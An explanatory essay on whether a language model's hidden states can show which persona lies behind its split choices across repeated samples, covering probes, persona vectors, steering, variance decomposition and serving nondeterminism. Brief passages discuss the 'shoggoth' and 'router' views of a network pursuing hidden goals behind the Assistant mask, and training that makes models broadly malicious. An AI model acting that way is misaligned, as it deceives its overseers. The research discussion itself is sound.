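# Can a language model's hidden states reveal a persona behind its choices?

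## What hidden states, personas and split choices are

Suppose a researcher asks a language model, a neural network that continues text, which of two tasks it would rather do. The researcher sends the prompt 100 times, and the model picks task A 70 times and task B 30 times, even though the prompt and the network's weights are the same each time. The proportions, 70 to 30, are the model's choice split on that prompt.

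All 100 replies may express a single persona that mildly prefers A. A persona is a character with stable traits and preferences that the model's text expresses, such as the helpful assistant that a chatbot presents by default. With a single persona, the 30 picks of B would be within-persona randomness, the variation that would remain if someone could hold the persona fixed. Alternatively, the replies may come from a persona mixture, in which some express a persona that nearly always picks A and others express one that nearly always picks B. The split would then depend on how often each persona appeared. The two explanations can also be combined. If three quarters of the replies express a persona that picks A 90% of the time, and the rest express one that picks A 10% of the time, the expected number of A picks is again 70.

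The tally alone is not enough to determine which of these happened. That also requires evidence from patterns across many choices or from the intermediate numbers the network computes.

### Where the randomness enters

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. As *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes, the network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Apart from small numerical differences between machines, the same text always gives the same probabilities, so if one reply to that text picks A and another picks B, the difference must start with a draw.

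How much the draws vary depends on a setting, the temperature T. The network gives each candidate token i a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

How often a model picks each option depends partly on the temperature the experimenter sets. If the whole reply is either A or B, and A has probability 0.70 at temperature 1, then A has probability 0.84 at temperature 0.5, and its probability approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how the way of asking affects a model's preferences, used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so its rankings barely changed between identical runs. This suits a comparison of question formats, but it makes a 70 to 30 split look the same as a 99 to 1 split.

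In a longer reply, the model predicts each token from the preceding text, including the tokens it has already drawn, called the sampled prefix. An early phrase can influence everything after it, including which character the reply seems to come from, and this makes a persona mixture possible.

### What repeated choices can show from outside

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave what amounts to the one-persona explanation a mathematical form. Their prompt describes two states of the world, labelled A and B, and asks for only the letter of the preferred one. Because repeated queries can give inconsistent answers, they record the probability of choosing x over y. They then treat each option's utility as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², which gives

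P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A 70% preference corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation. There is one ranking, and noise blurs it. Among the largest models they tested, the probability that three options formed a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x) fell below 1%.

However, they pool answers over both orders of presentation, which can create a split. A model that picks A every time when A comes first, and 40% of the time when A comes second, also ends up at 70%. Wording has similar effects. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), which ran 400 random trials per prompt, found that preferences appear under some prompts and not others, and that models seem to favour whichever option comes first when the prompt is phrased as a command. These differences are between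 prompts, but a persona mixture, in the sense that matters for the 100 replies, has to show up among samples of one prompt.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) argues that a single noisy ranking is the wrong way to describe a language model's choices. If three equally common personas have the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each persona is perfectly consistent, but in their pooled choices A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three. One ranking with equal, independent noise on every option cannot produce this cycle because it must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if i beats j and j beats k at least half the time, then i beats k at least as often as the larger of those two rates.

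They tested this on seven open-weight models with four tasks: choosing which joke is funnier, whom a runaway car should hit, which US city has more people, and which isotope has the longer half-life. In nearly every combination of model and task, the rule failed by more than chance would explain, and the models' preferences remained intransitive even when the wording and order were kept fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. A statistical model that first draws one of several rankings and then applies it with some noise often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking did.

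This is weaker evidence for personas than it may seem. The rule assumes the same noise for every option, but Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ, and a single ranking with unequal noise can break the rule, though it cannot produce an outright cycle like the athlete's. Fitting OLMo 3 7B's answers about city populations also took the equivalent of almost five rankings, and it is hard to see what five personas would disagree about on that topic. The fitting method becomes less reliable at about that number. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the car dilemmas and about three for jokes. Chawla and colleagues say only that models behave as if several rankings were at work, and they name other possible sources of cycles that they did not model, such as comparing options along several dimensions at once.

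### Hidden states and probes

The network is a stack of layers. At every token, each layer computes a vector, typically several thousand numbers long, called a hidden state or activation. The last layer's hidden state at the newest token yields the scores z that the software uses to draw the next token. The pre-reply state is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins. It is the same in all 100 samples, which limits what it can reveal about any one of them.

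To read information out of hidden states, researchers mostly use a linear probe:

ŷ = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w a vector of weights, b a constant and ŷ the prediction. The researcher collects many hidden states with known outcomes and chooses w and b to make the squared errors small, usually with a penalty on large weights. Because each state contains thousands of numbers, a probe can fit accidents of its training examples, so it should be judged only on held-out data. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used 4,000 tasks to fit their probe, 1,000 others to set the penalty and a further 1,000 to test it. They trained it to predict each task's utility, which they computed from many pairwise choices. The weight vector of such a probe is called a preference direction. The probe learns differences between tasks, and therefore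 between prompts, but its training doesn't teach it to distinguish samples of the same prompt.

The common score for yes-or-no outcomes is AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Whether, Not Which* (2026), a study of how models represent emotion, uses AUROC to score its probes. AUROC measures only ranking, so a probe that puts every A reply at 0.52 and every B reply at 0.51 scores 1, though its probabilities would be useless for estimating a choice split.

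A high score may also reflect only the wording of the text. If the model likes cooking tasks and dislikes tax forms, a probe can do well by detecting the topic, which is evident from the prompt alone. To check for this, researchers use a text baseline, a second predictor that is given only the text, often as an embedding (a vector summarising the text) from another model. Gilg and colleagues trained their baseline on the same utilities as the probe, and they concede that an embedding may carry some evaluative information of its own.

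The wording of a user's message can account for much of the variation in a persona measure taken from hidden states. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how close a model's hidden states were to those of its default assistant persona over long conversations. An embedding of the user's latest message, computed without access to the model's states, accounted for 53 to 77% of the variance in that measure on the next reply. Someone who had only probed the model might have attributed all of that variance to an inner persona state.

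### Persona directions and steering

That closeness measure is a projection onto a persona direction, also known as a persona vector. The formula is a difference of means:

v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without the trait)

Projecting a new hidden state h onto v gives a score, s = h·v, which is divided by the length of v if that length should not matter. A high score means the state resembles the trait side of the contrast.

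*Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) applies the method to altruism in a small model, Qwen 2.5-7B. Sun and Zhang had another model write 50 moral dilemmas, then put each one to Qwen under five prefixes with instructions to answer altruistically and five with instructions to do the reverse. They averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in each reply. A third model rated the replies for altruism from 0 to 100, and they kept only the pairs in which the altruistic reply scored at least 50 and its counterpart below 50. Subtracting the average for one kind of reply from the average for the other gives a vector for each layer, and they used the one from layer 20 of 28. Lu and colleagues used a similar method on a larger scale, with 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and 1,200 replies per role. Their Assistant Axis is the average hidden state under default behaviour minus the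 average over the roles the model fully played.

Both methods average over reply tokens and contrast replies to different instructions, so using the resulting direction to sort 100 uninstructed replies to one prompt is an extrapolation. Sun and Zhang found that prefixes urging self-interest gave about the same projections as no prefix at all, so a low altruism score need not indicate a selfish persona. Lu and colleagues found that the main dimensions along which roles differ covered between 19 and 34% of the variation in hidden states during ordinary chat in their three models, and they suspect that much of the rest concerns content and syntax. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that directions for the same trait differ depending on which persona the model is playing, which makes it harder to use one direction as a fixed measure.

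Projection only reads. To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers steer, which means adding the vector to the hidden state while the model generates:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets how strongly the vector pushes the model toward the trait, and a negative α pushes it away. If choices change with α, the direction has some causal influence on them. It is less clear why one vector should alter behaviour in many unrelated contexts. Beckmann and Butlin, in *Where is the Mind?* (2026), propose that persona vectors are gateway features, meaning that a single direction gives access to a broad set of computations already stored in the weights. If they are right, two samples that express different personas should differ in far more than whether they choose A or B.

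### Where the persona idea comes from

The idea comes from pre-training, in which a network learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents by many authors. It predicts better if it can infer what sort of author is writing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, showed this with a toy encyclopedia written by three types of author. The first type believes one set of propositions, the second believes another set, and the third believes both. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of the encyclopedia's articles without author labels. The articles the network generated fell into the three types in roughly equal numbers, and a linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token identified the type with 98% accuracy on held-out articles. When Andreas set the initial hidden state to the average for the first type of author, the network produced that author's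 propositions 89% of the time.

This is a small persona mixture where the right answer is known in advance, and it shows that a hidden state can encode an author's identity. But the probe reads a state several tokens into the text. Andreas points out that a language model is not tied to any set of beliefs at the start, and that information about the speaker enters token by token, partly by chance.

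In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus distinguished the simulator (the network and the predictive rule it has learned) from the characters it simulates, in the essay *Simulators*. One network can generate characters with opposite goals, so the goals belong to the characters. Shanahan and colleagues developed this idea using the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, has it reveal the object, and then regenerates that last answer. The chatbot sometimes names a different object that fits the earlier answers equally well, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues likewise treat the chatbot's character as a distribution that narrows as the conversation goes on. They take no position on whether the network represents the candidate characters internally, so on their account samples should vary, but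 a probe may or may not find a persona state.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to commercial assistants. They propose that pre-training teaches a network a distribution over personas. Post-training, in which developers train the network on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", then acts as evidence, raising the weight of personas that would give the trained answers and lowering the weight of the others. In the formal statement of the model, the outcome is still a distribution, so chance and context continue to affect which version of the Assistant appears in a given reply. They explicitly do not claim that there is one coherent Assistant. The model therefore allows for persona mixtures but does not specify their size, and the 100 replies might all express nearly the same Assistant.

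*Whether, Not Which* found that probes for emotion in hidden states score the same AUROC before and after post-training, as we would expect if post-training selects from what the network already contains. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona directions keep changing throughout pre-training, though they change most early on. Marks and colleagues warn that representations inherited from pre-training may be the easiest to interpret, which would bias the evidence towards their own view.

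A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that most of the evidence for the persona selection model consists of results explained after the fact. For example, training a language model to write insecure code makes it malicious in general. The commenter argued that if the language model had stayed benign, one could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers and counted that as support too. A co-author of the post replied that the flaws in the training examples are inserted for no apparent reason, and pointed to a cleaner case, in which training on archaic bird names led a language model to answer as if it were the nineteenth century. The commenter admitted that this case was harder to explain away. The request for predictions made in advance still seems fair.

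The account leaves open whether anything lies behind the personas. Anthropic, where the work originated, is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confident that it is a complete explanation or will remain a good one. The "shoggoth" view, at one extreme, is that the network has goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask. The view at the other extreme is that the network is like an operating system that runs the simulation, and all goals belong to the characters. The "router" view, between these two, is that post-training may have built a simple mechanism that selects which persona to express, and that the selection could serve a goal that no persona has. This view is the troublesome one for split choices, because each persona's share would then reflect a goal as well as chance.

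Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, and let the model continue the user's sentence about how the coin fell. When heads meant a task the model favours and tails meant a harmful one, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The pre-trained network it was built from typically gave the two outcomes about even odds. The Assistant's preferences had influenced a line written as the user. A shoggoth with the same preferences would explain this, but so would Assistant traits spreading to everything the network writes. Marks and colleagues do not think the result favours either explanation by much.

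## Why the state before the reply cannot tell repeated samples apart

One argument for a persona behind split choices starts from a successful probe. It has three premises:

1. A probe can predict a model's choices from its pre-reply state.
2. Choices that a probe can predict in this way come from a persona state.
3. A persona state explains why the model picks A in some samples and B in others.

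There is good evidence that probes can predict a model's answer from its hidden state before the reply. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer multiple-choice questions by writing an explanation first and its answer last. They trained a linear classifier to predict that answer from the hidden state at the final token of the prompt, in layer 18 of 32. The classifier beat chance on all eight sets of questions, and it predicted the model's answer correctly 88% of the time on ARC, a set of science questions. Similar probes could often predict whether the model would refuse a request.

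It is doubtful that predicting a model's choice from its hidden state reveals a persona. In one of Ashok and May's examples, the model must say whether osteoclasts deposit or resorb bone, and a state could predict its answer by encoding a little biology. Even if every predictable choice did come from a persona, the claim about the split would not follow. Ashok and May's classifier was trained on one label per prompt. Like the preference probe of Gilg and colleagues, it distinguishes between prompts, while the split is a difference among replies to a single prompt.

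### The same state every time

With the weights and prompt fixed, only the random draws can make two replies differ. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) state this formally in *Vosti*, a study of how to make language models run reproducibly, but they also require the serving system's configuration to stay fixed.

The sampling procedure makes this concrete. As Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, explain, most modern serving software adds a random number g_i, multiplied by the temperature, to each token's score and takes the token with the highest total:

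token = argmax_i (z_i + T·g_i)

The random numbers g_i come from a Gumbel distribution, which makes each token win exactly as often as its probability requires. Suppose A has probability 0.70 and B has 0.30 at temperature 1. Then A's score is higher by ln(0.70/0.30), about 0.85, and B wins only if its random number exceeds A's by more than that, which happens 30% of the time. The hidden state determines this gap, which is the same in all 100 samples, while the random numbers come from a seed unrelated to the hidden state. When Karvonen and colleagues recomputed replies with the original seed, more than 98% of the tokens matched.

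A probe on the pre-reply state therefore receives the same input 100 times and must give the same output each time. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, proves a result with the same logic for a different problem, decoding the path a model did not choose. If two cases give a decoder identical inputs but have different right answers, the decoder can be right about only one of them, so its accuracy on such pairs cannot exceed 0.5. Guessing at random does no better on average. The same limit applies to the choice split when a reply that picked A is paired with a reply to the same prompt that picked B. It also applies to a nonlinear probe, or one that reads every layer at every prompt token, because those inputs are fixed too.

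Sion cautions that the model may already have committed to an answer when the pre-reply state is recorded. But all 100 replies would share that commitment. If the model had committed to A, the split would be close to 100 to 0.

A persona in the state before the reply could still explain the proportions. Perhaps the prompt evokes a diligent character, and a prompt that evoked a lazy one would lower the rate of A from 70% to 20%. That would explain why p, the probability of choosing A, is 0.7 on this prompt, but not why the twelfth reply picked A and the thirteenth picked B. The third premise is persuasive partly because "explains the split" can mean explaining the proportions or explaining the individual choices.

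### How much a probe can explain

The law of total variance puts a number on the limit. Let Y be 1 if a reply picks A and 0 if it picks B, and let p vary from prompt to prompt. Because Y² = Y, the variance of Y on one prompt is p − p², or p(1 − p). Its average over prompts is E[p] − E[p²]. The variance of p itself is E[p²] − E[p]². When we add the two, E[p²] cancels and leaves E[p] − E[p]², which is the variance of Y over all replies to all prompts:

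Var(Y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

E[p(1 − p)] is the variation among replies to the same prompt, and Var(p) is the variation between prompts. A probe that reads the state before the reply can explain at most Var(p).

If every prompt in a collection has p = 0.5, the choices split 50:50 overall and Var(Y) is 0.25. Var(p) is 0, so all of the variance in Y lies within prompts. A probe that reads the state before the reply may detect each prompt's topic or tone, or a persona, but none of these is related to the choice, so no such probe has an expected AUROC above 0.5.

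In the other collection, half the prompts have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, so E[p(1 − p)] is 0.09 and Var(p) is 0.16. A perfect probe gives the first half a high score and the second half a low score. High-scoring prompts produce 90% of the replies that pick A and 10% of the replies that pick B. A random A reply therefore outranks a random B reply with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and ties with it with probability 0.18. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.90. The probe explains 0.16 of the total variance of 0.25, or 64%. But it gives all 100 replies to any single prompt the same score, so its AUROC on that prompt is 0.5.

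The best possible accuracy for a pre-reply probe is the larger of p and 1 − p, averaged over prompts. This is 0.5 for the first collection and 0.9 for the second. Ashok and May's probe missed on 12% of the ARC questions, which may be because the probe was imperfect or, if the replies were sampled, because the model sometimes gave its less likely answer. Only resampling each prompt could separate these two explanations. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trains some of its probes on a prompt's expected success rate, which better matches what a pre-reply state can determine.

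Ashok and May point out that if the written explanation influences the answer, some states before the reply will not contain enough information to predict it. They therefore used the probe's prediction only when it was confident, and otherwise let the model write out its reply. Over 27 datasets this cut computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4%. A good probe should not be confident about a prompt on which the model's answers split evenly, so these successes probably come mostly from prompts on which the answers vary little between samples.

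Variation within prompts can be large. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used the same formula to study benchmark scores and found that resampling usually added more noise to a comparison between two models than the choice of questions did. Subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels much of the effect of question difficulty, so we should not expect the same ratio of resampling noise to question noise in a single model's preferences.

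### One-token answers

When a model answers with one token, as in the experiments of Mazeika and colleagues, sampling that token is the only random step, so there is no earlier sampled text in which a persona could emerge. If the probability p of answering A is 0.7, all of the answer's variance of 0.21 comes from that step, and nothing in the network distinguishes an A sample from a B sample before the letter is sampled.

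The hidden states do differ after the letter, which could mislead a researcher who reads them too late. In the earlier mixture, three quarters of the weight is on a persona that picks A 90% of the time, and the rest is on one that picks it 10% of the time. If the model updates by Bayes' rule, drawing B cuts the first persona's weight from 0.75 to 0.25. A probe on the next state might then find different personas in the A replies and the B replies, but the choice would have caused that difference.

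### Answers after sampled reasoning

If the model writes some reasoning before its choice, the samples can come apart earlier. Let q be the probability of A given the prompt and the sampled prefix. The same law then applies within one prompt:

p(1 − p) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q)

Suppose p is 0.5, and the first sentence moves q to 0.9 in half the samples and to 0.1 in the other half. These are the figures from the second collection above, but here they describe replies to one prompt. A perfect probe at the end of the first sentence would have an AUROC of 0.90, while the pre-reply probe's AUROC would still be 0.5.

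Early tokens might change an answer by settling a persona. A reply that opens with a joke may continue in the voice of a joker, who prefers the sillier task. But small differences in wording can also change an answer without an apparent change of character. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with greedy decoding and varied only the hardware and the number of requests processed together. The replies diverged on over 90% of the problems in MATH500, a set of maths questions. In one example, two runs diverged at a word where the first run's probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have", while in the second run "have" was ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point. Nothing about "know" and "have" suggests two personas. On a harder maths test, such divergences made the model's accuracy vary across setups with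 a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, or fewer than three of the test's 30 problems.

A probe that improves as the reply goes on is also weak evidence of a persona. For any model, Var(q) stays the same or rises with each new token until the answer appears and q is 0 or 1. In the osteoclast example, Ashok and May note that a reader could work out the answer once the model had written "reabsorption", well before it named an option. A persona explanation has to predict more than the text written so far already does.

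### Paraphrases and swapped options

Two wordings of a question are different prompts, and the network computes a different pre-reply state for each, though a researcher may think of them as the same question. The model described earlier always picks A when A comes first and picks it 40% of the time when A comes second. When the replies are pooled, the split is 70 to 30 and the variance is 0.21, of which 0.12 lies within prompts and 0.09 between them. A probe that detected only which option came first would reach an AUROC of 0.86. Anyone who described the pooled replies as repeated samples of one question might mistake this score for evidence of a persona that leans towards A.

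*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) avoids this confusion by treating questions, wordings and repeated runs as separate sources of variance. A change of wording may change the persona, since formal phrasing could evoke a more formal character, and a pre-reply probe could detect that. The effect would still be a difference between prompts. A useful check is to compute the AUROC separately for each exact prompt. If a pre-reply probe reliably scores above 0.5 within a single prompt, the most likely explanation is an unnoticed difference between runs, such as a date that the software inserted into the prompt.

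### Rounding on real servers

The argument so far has assumed that the same prompt gives exactly the same state, but on real servers it often does not. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the variation to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and when the batch size changes, the software may add numbers in a different order.

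Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that in bf16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size moved the hidden state at the last prompt token by a median of about 1% of its length in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and about half that in Gemma 3 4B. With 32-bit numbers, almost all the Llama and Qwen states were identical to the last bit across batch sizes. The differences had no consistent direction, so they are unlikely to reflect a shift in persona. Changes in batch size and number format altered only 0.076% of the classifications made by probes trained to classify the prompts.

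Token probabilities vary most between runs of the same prompt when the choice is split. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each prompt 50 times and recorded the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens at every step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The larger variations were among tokens with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. This pattern follows from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. With two options, a small change δ in the score gap changes an option's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is 0.25δ at p = 0.5 but only 0.01δ at p = 0.99.

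Even the larger variations would barely help a pre-reply probe predict the choice. Suppose rounding moves p between 0.475 and 0.525 on an evenly split one-token choice. The variance of p is then at most 0.000625, or 0.25% of the total variance in the choice, and a perfect probe would reach an AUROC of 0.525 at best. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) observe that ordinary temperature sampling "far outweighs" this kind of variation.

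Greedy decoding is an exception because it involves no random draw, so any difference between replies must come from differences in the computation. Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct replies. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". A sensitive enough probe might have told the two groups apart just before they diverged, but it would have been detecting numerical differences caused by server load. When the lab kept the order of additions in the computation the same regardless of load, all 1,000 replies were identical.

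The differences could be larger for two reasons. Karvonen and colleagues point out that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, the parts used can depend on other people's requests in the same batch. The weights may also change between samples if the researcher does not control the model. Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes to the model or the system running it. A hundred replies collected over several weeks might therefore come from two different models.

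Software that fixes the order of operations reduces variation between batches but does not always eliminate it. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving programs, and found that changing the batch never altered the scores for Llama 3.1 8B but sometimes did for Gemma 3 4B. These modes also slow generation. *Detent* (2026) reported between 1.6 and 10 times the usual time per token. A faster option for a probing study is to process the prompt once and draw all 100 replies from the stored result, so that they share one pre-reply state.

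### Two questions in place of one

For replies longer than one token, the question about repeated samples is whether early sampled tokens put the model into a persona state that then decides the choice. To test this, researchers have to read hidden states after the samples begin to differ, as experiments with sampled prefixes do, and then alter the persona state to see whether the choice changes.

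Whether several personas contribute to the fixed probabilities is a separate question. A pre-reply state that gives A a probability of 0.7 may represent one persona or combine several according to their persona weights. The pre-reply state is the right place to look for this, because the question is how one state produces that probability. The two questions could have different answers. A model might combine several personas before it replies and then write reasoning that never favours any of them, or it might begin with one persona and drift into another because of an unlikely early token.

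## How one hidden state can carry weights over several personas

When one pre-reply state combines several personas, researchers usually write the combination as a weighted average:

p(y|x) = Σ_c p(c|x) p(y|c,x)

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible answer and c is a persona. The persona weight p(c|x) is the probability that the text comes from persona c, and the weights add up to 1. The other factor, p(y|c,x), is the probability that persona c would answer y at this point. Unless it is 0 or 1, there is within-persona randomness. For the mixture in the opening example, the formula gives 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70.

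If a model works this way, it has not chosen a persona before the reply begins, and the state contains only the weights.

Choi and Li (2024) gave an early statement of the formula for personas in *PICLe*, crediting Wolf and colleagues with the idea of splitting a model into persona distributions. They used the formula to choose examples for a prompt. By Bayes' rule, adding a statement s to the prompt multiplies the weight of persona c by p(s|c)/p(s), so the best examples are statements that are much more likely under the persona than under the model as a whole. Choi and Li estimated p(s|c) by briefly training a copy of the model on the persona's statements. They tested the method on 99 personas by asking the model whether it would say each of a set of statements. Llama 2 7B gave the target persona's answer 65.5% of the time without examples, 79.7% with three random examples and 88.1% with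 three examples chosen by the ratio.

These scores record only which answer was more likely, so they are little help in measuring how a model's choices would split across repeated samples. With the chosen examples, the older model GPT-J favored the persona's answer 67% of the time, but the average probability of its preferred answer was only 51%, so repeated samples would have split almost evenly. For Llama 2 the average was 97%, so there is little split to explain.

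The formula helped Choi and Li pick examples, but that doesn't show that the model computes a weighted average. Any probability can be written as a weighted average of others in countless ways. For example, 0.7 could be the average of two equally weighted personas' rates, 0.9 and 0.5, or a single persona's rate with a weight of 1. The formula becomes a testable claim about a model only when something else determines the personas' answer rates or their weights.

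In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) used the same formula with tasks, which are easier to identify than personas. They gave Llama 3 70B a prompt with 20 worked additions in each of four formats (digits, English, French and Spanish), shuffled together, and then the problem 91 + 83. The right answers in the four formats had probabilities between 0.11 and 0.52, totalling 0.98. Each task has one right answer, so these probabilities can be read as the weights. The weights did not match the share of examples, which was a quarter for each format.

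Xiong and colleagues then looked for the blend inside a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. They took the middle-layer vectors that the model computes after examples of each of two tasks, averaged them, and put the result into a run on a new problem. This is a form of activation patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run into another. The model gave probability to both tasks' answers, and changing the weights in the average changed the proportions. However, it also gave more probability to irrelevant answers than it did with a real mixed prompt, and the proportions followed the weights less evenly. They conclude that averaging the vectors is enough to produce a split between tasks but doesn't fully explain how the model does it.

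Unlike these tasks, personas that answer yes-or-no questions have overlapping answers. Two personas may both say yes, but at different rates, so we can no longer infer each persona's weight from the output.

### Evidence and steering in log-odds

With only two candidates, a persona c and everything else, c′, it is convenient to replace the weight with its log-odds, L = ln( p(c|x) / p(c′|x) ). Bayes' rule then becomes a sum:

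L = ln( p(c) / p(c′) ) + ln( p(x|c) / p(x|c′) )

The prior log-odds, ln( p(c) / p(c′) ), measure how likely persona c was relative to c′ before the text, and the other term measures the evidence in the text. Text is evidence only if the two personas would produce it at different rates. Marks and colleagues apply the same principle to training on insecure code. This training does not make an assistant broadly malicious if the user's message in each example asks for insecure code, because a well-meaning assistant would also write it when asked, so the example is not evidence of malice.

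Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the sum into a quantitative model of how prompts and steering change answers. They used five questionnaires, for psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each has 1,000 items that ask whether a statement is something the model would say. The persona would answer yes to half of them and no to the rest. Before the test question they placed up to 128 other questions, all answered as the persona would answer them, and recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They repeated this while steering with a persona direction at various strengths. Their formula for the persona's log-odds is

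L = b + γN^(1−α) + a·m

where N is the number of answered questions in the prompt, m is the steering strength and b is the prior log-odds. The constants γ and α set how fast the evidence builds up, with a positive α making each further example count for less, and a sets the effect of steering. The predicted probability of the persona's answer is 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

Log-odds can explain why a small push sometimes has a large effect and sometimes hardly any. Adding 2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. A persona with a weight of 0.10 has odds of 1 to 9, so adding 2 raises its weight to 0.45. A persona with a weight of 0.0025 has odds of 1 to 399, so the same addition raises its weight only to 0.018. In the second case, an experimenter might conclude that the push had failed, even though one or two more of the same size would make the persona apparent.

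The formula also predicts that the persona's answer becomes the more likely one when L passes 0. If b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, then L without steering is −6 + √N, which reaches 0 at 36 examples. Steering that adds 2 to L lowers this crossover to 16 examples.

The predictions were accurate. For Llama 3.1 8B, they had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting, and 0.97 with the actual crossover points. The overall correlation was 0.98 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. It was 0.98 for Llama 3.1 70B, which began to match the personas after only a few examples. But the formula has limits. With very strong steering, the probability of the persona's answer drifted to 0.5 no matter how many examples came before it. In at least one other model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

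These results are less clearly about personas. Bigelow and colleagues also tested a task in which the prompt swaps the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news, and the formula's predictions correlated with the results at 0.96. Learning swapped labels requires no change of character, so the formula seems to describe how models move between any two ways of answering. The fit also can't confirm that steering changes the prior while examples supply evidence. The formula adds the two together, so counting the steering term, a·m, as evidence instead would leave every prediction the same.

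The formula also treats the probability of the persona's answer as equal to the persona's weight, which assumes that the persona always gives the matching answer and the alternative never does. Under that assumption, a single matching example would rule out the alternative and raise the weight to 1, but the smaller models often needed many examples. The fitted γ compensates for this mismatch. A single persona that becomes steadily more callous as the examples accumulate could produce the same curve.

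Each fitted value is an average over 100 randomly drawn sets of examples and questions, so a value of 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that repeated samples of any one prompt would split evenly. Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits these averages better than it fits the raw data.

### Reading the weights from a hidden state

Bigelow and colleagues inferred the weights from the model's answers. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for such weights in hidden states, starting with small networks trained on artificial data. In one experiment, each training sequence listed the rolls of one of several biased dice but didn't identify the die. To predict the next roll well, the network had to infer which die was in use.

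Suppose we pick one of two dice at random and roll it repeatedly. The first die lands on six half the time, and the second a sixth of the time. Each starts with a weight of 0.5. Rolling a six raises the first die's weight to 0.75, and a second six raises it to 0.9. A network that predicts the rolls as well as possible must keep track of something equivalent to these weights, which may or may not be visible in its hidden states.

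For each source k (here, a die), Yan and colleagues define a task vector θ_k as the average hidden state late in sequences from that source, minus the average over all sources. They then state four properties that the hidden states might have:

- **P0.** Late in a long sequence, the hidden state depends only on the source and the current token.
- **P1.** The two contribute separately, so h ≈ μ + θ_k + ν, where μ is the overall average and ν is a vector for the current token.
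- **P2.** Earlier in the sequence, when the source is still uncertain, a weighted average of task vectors takes the place of θ_k. This gives h ≈ μ + Σ_k β_k θ_k + ν, with weights β_k that are never negative and add up to 1.
- **P3.** Each weight β_k is close to the posterior probability of source k, meaning the probability that Bayes' rule gives it after the tokens so far.

If P3 holds for the two dice, the hidden state after two sixes should contain 0.9θ_1 + 0.1θ_2, and a researcher could read the network's uncertainty from the state's coordinates.

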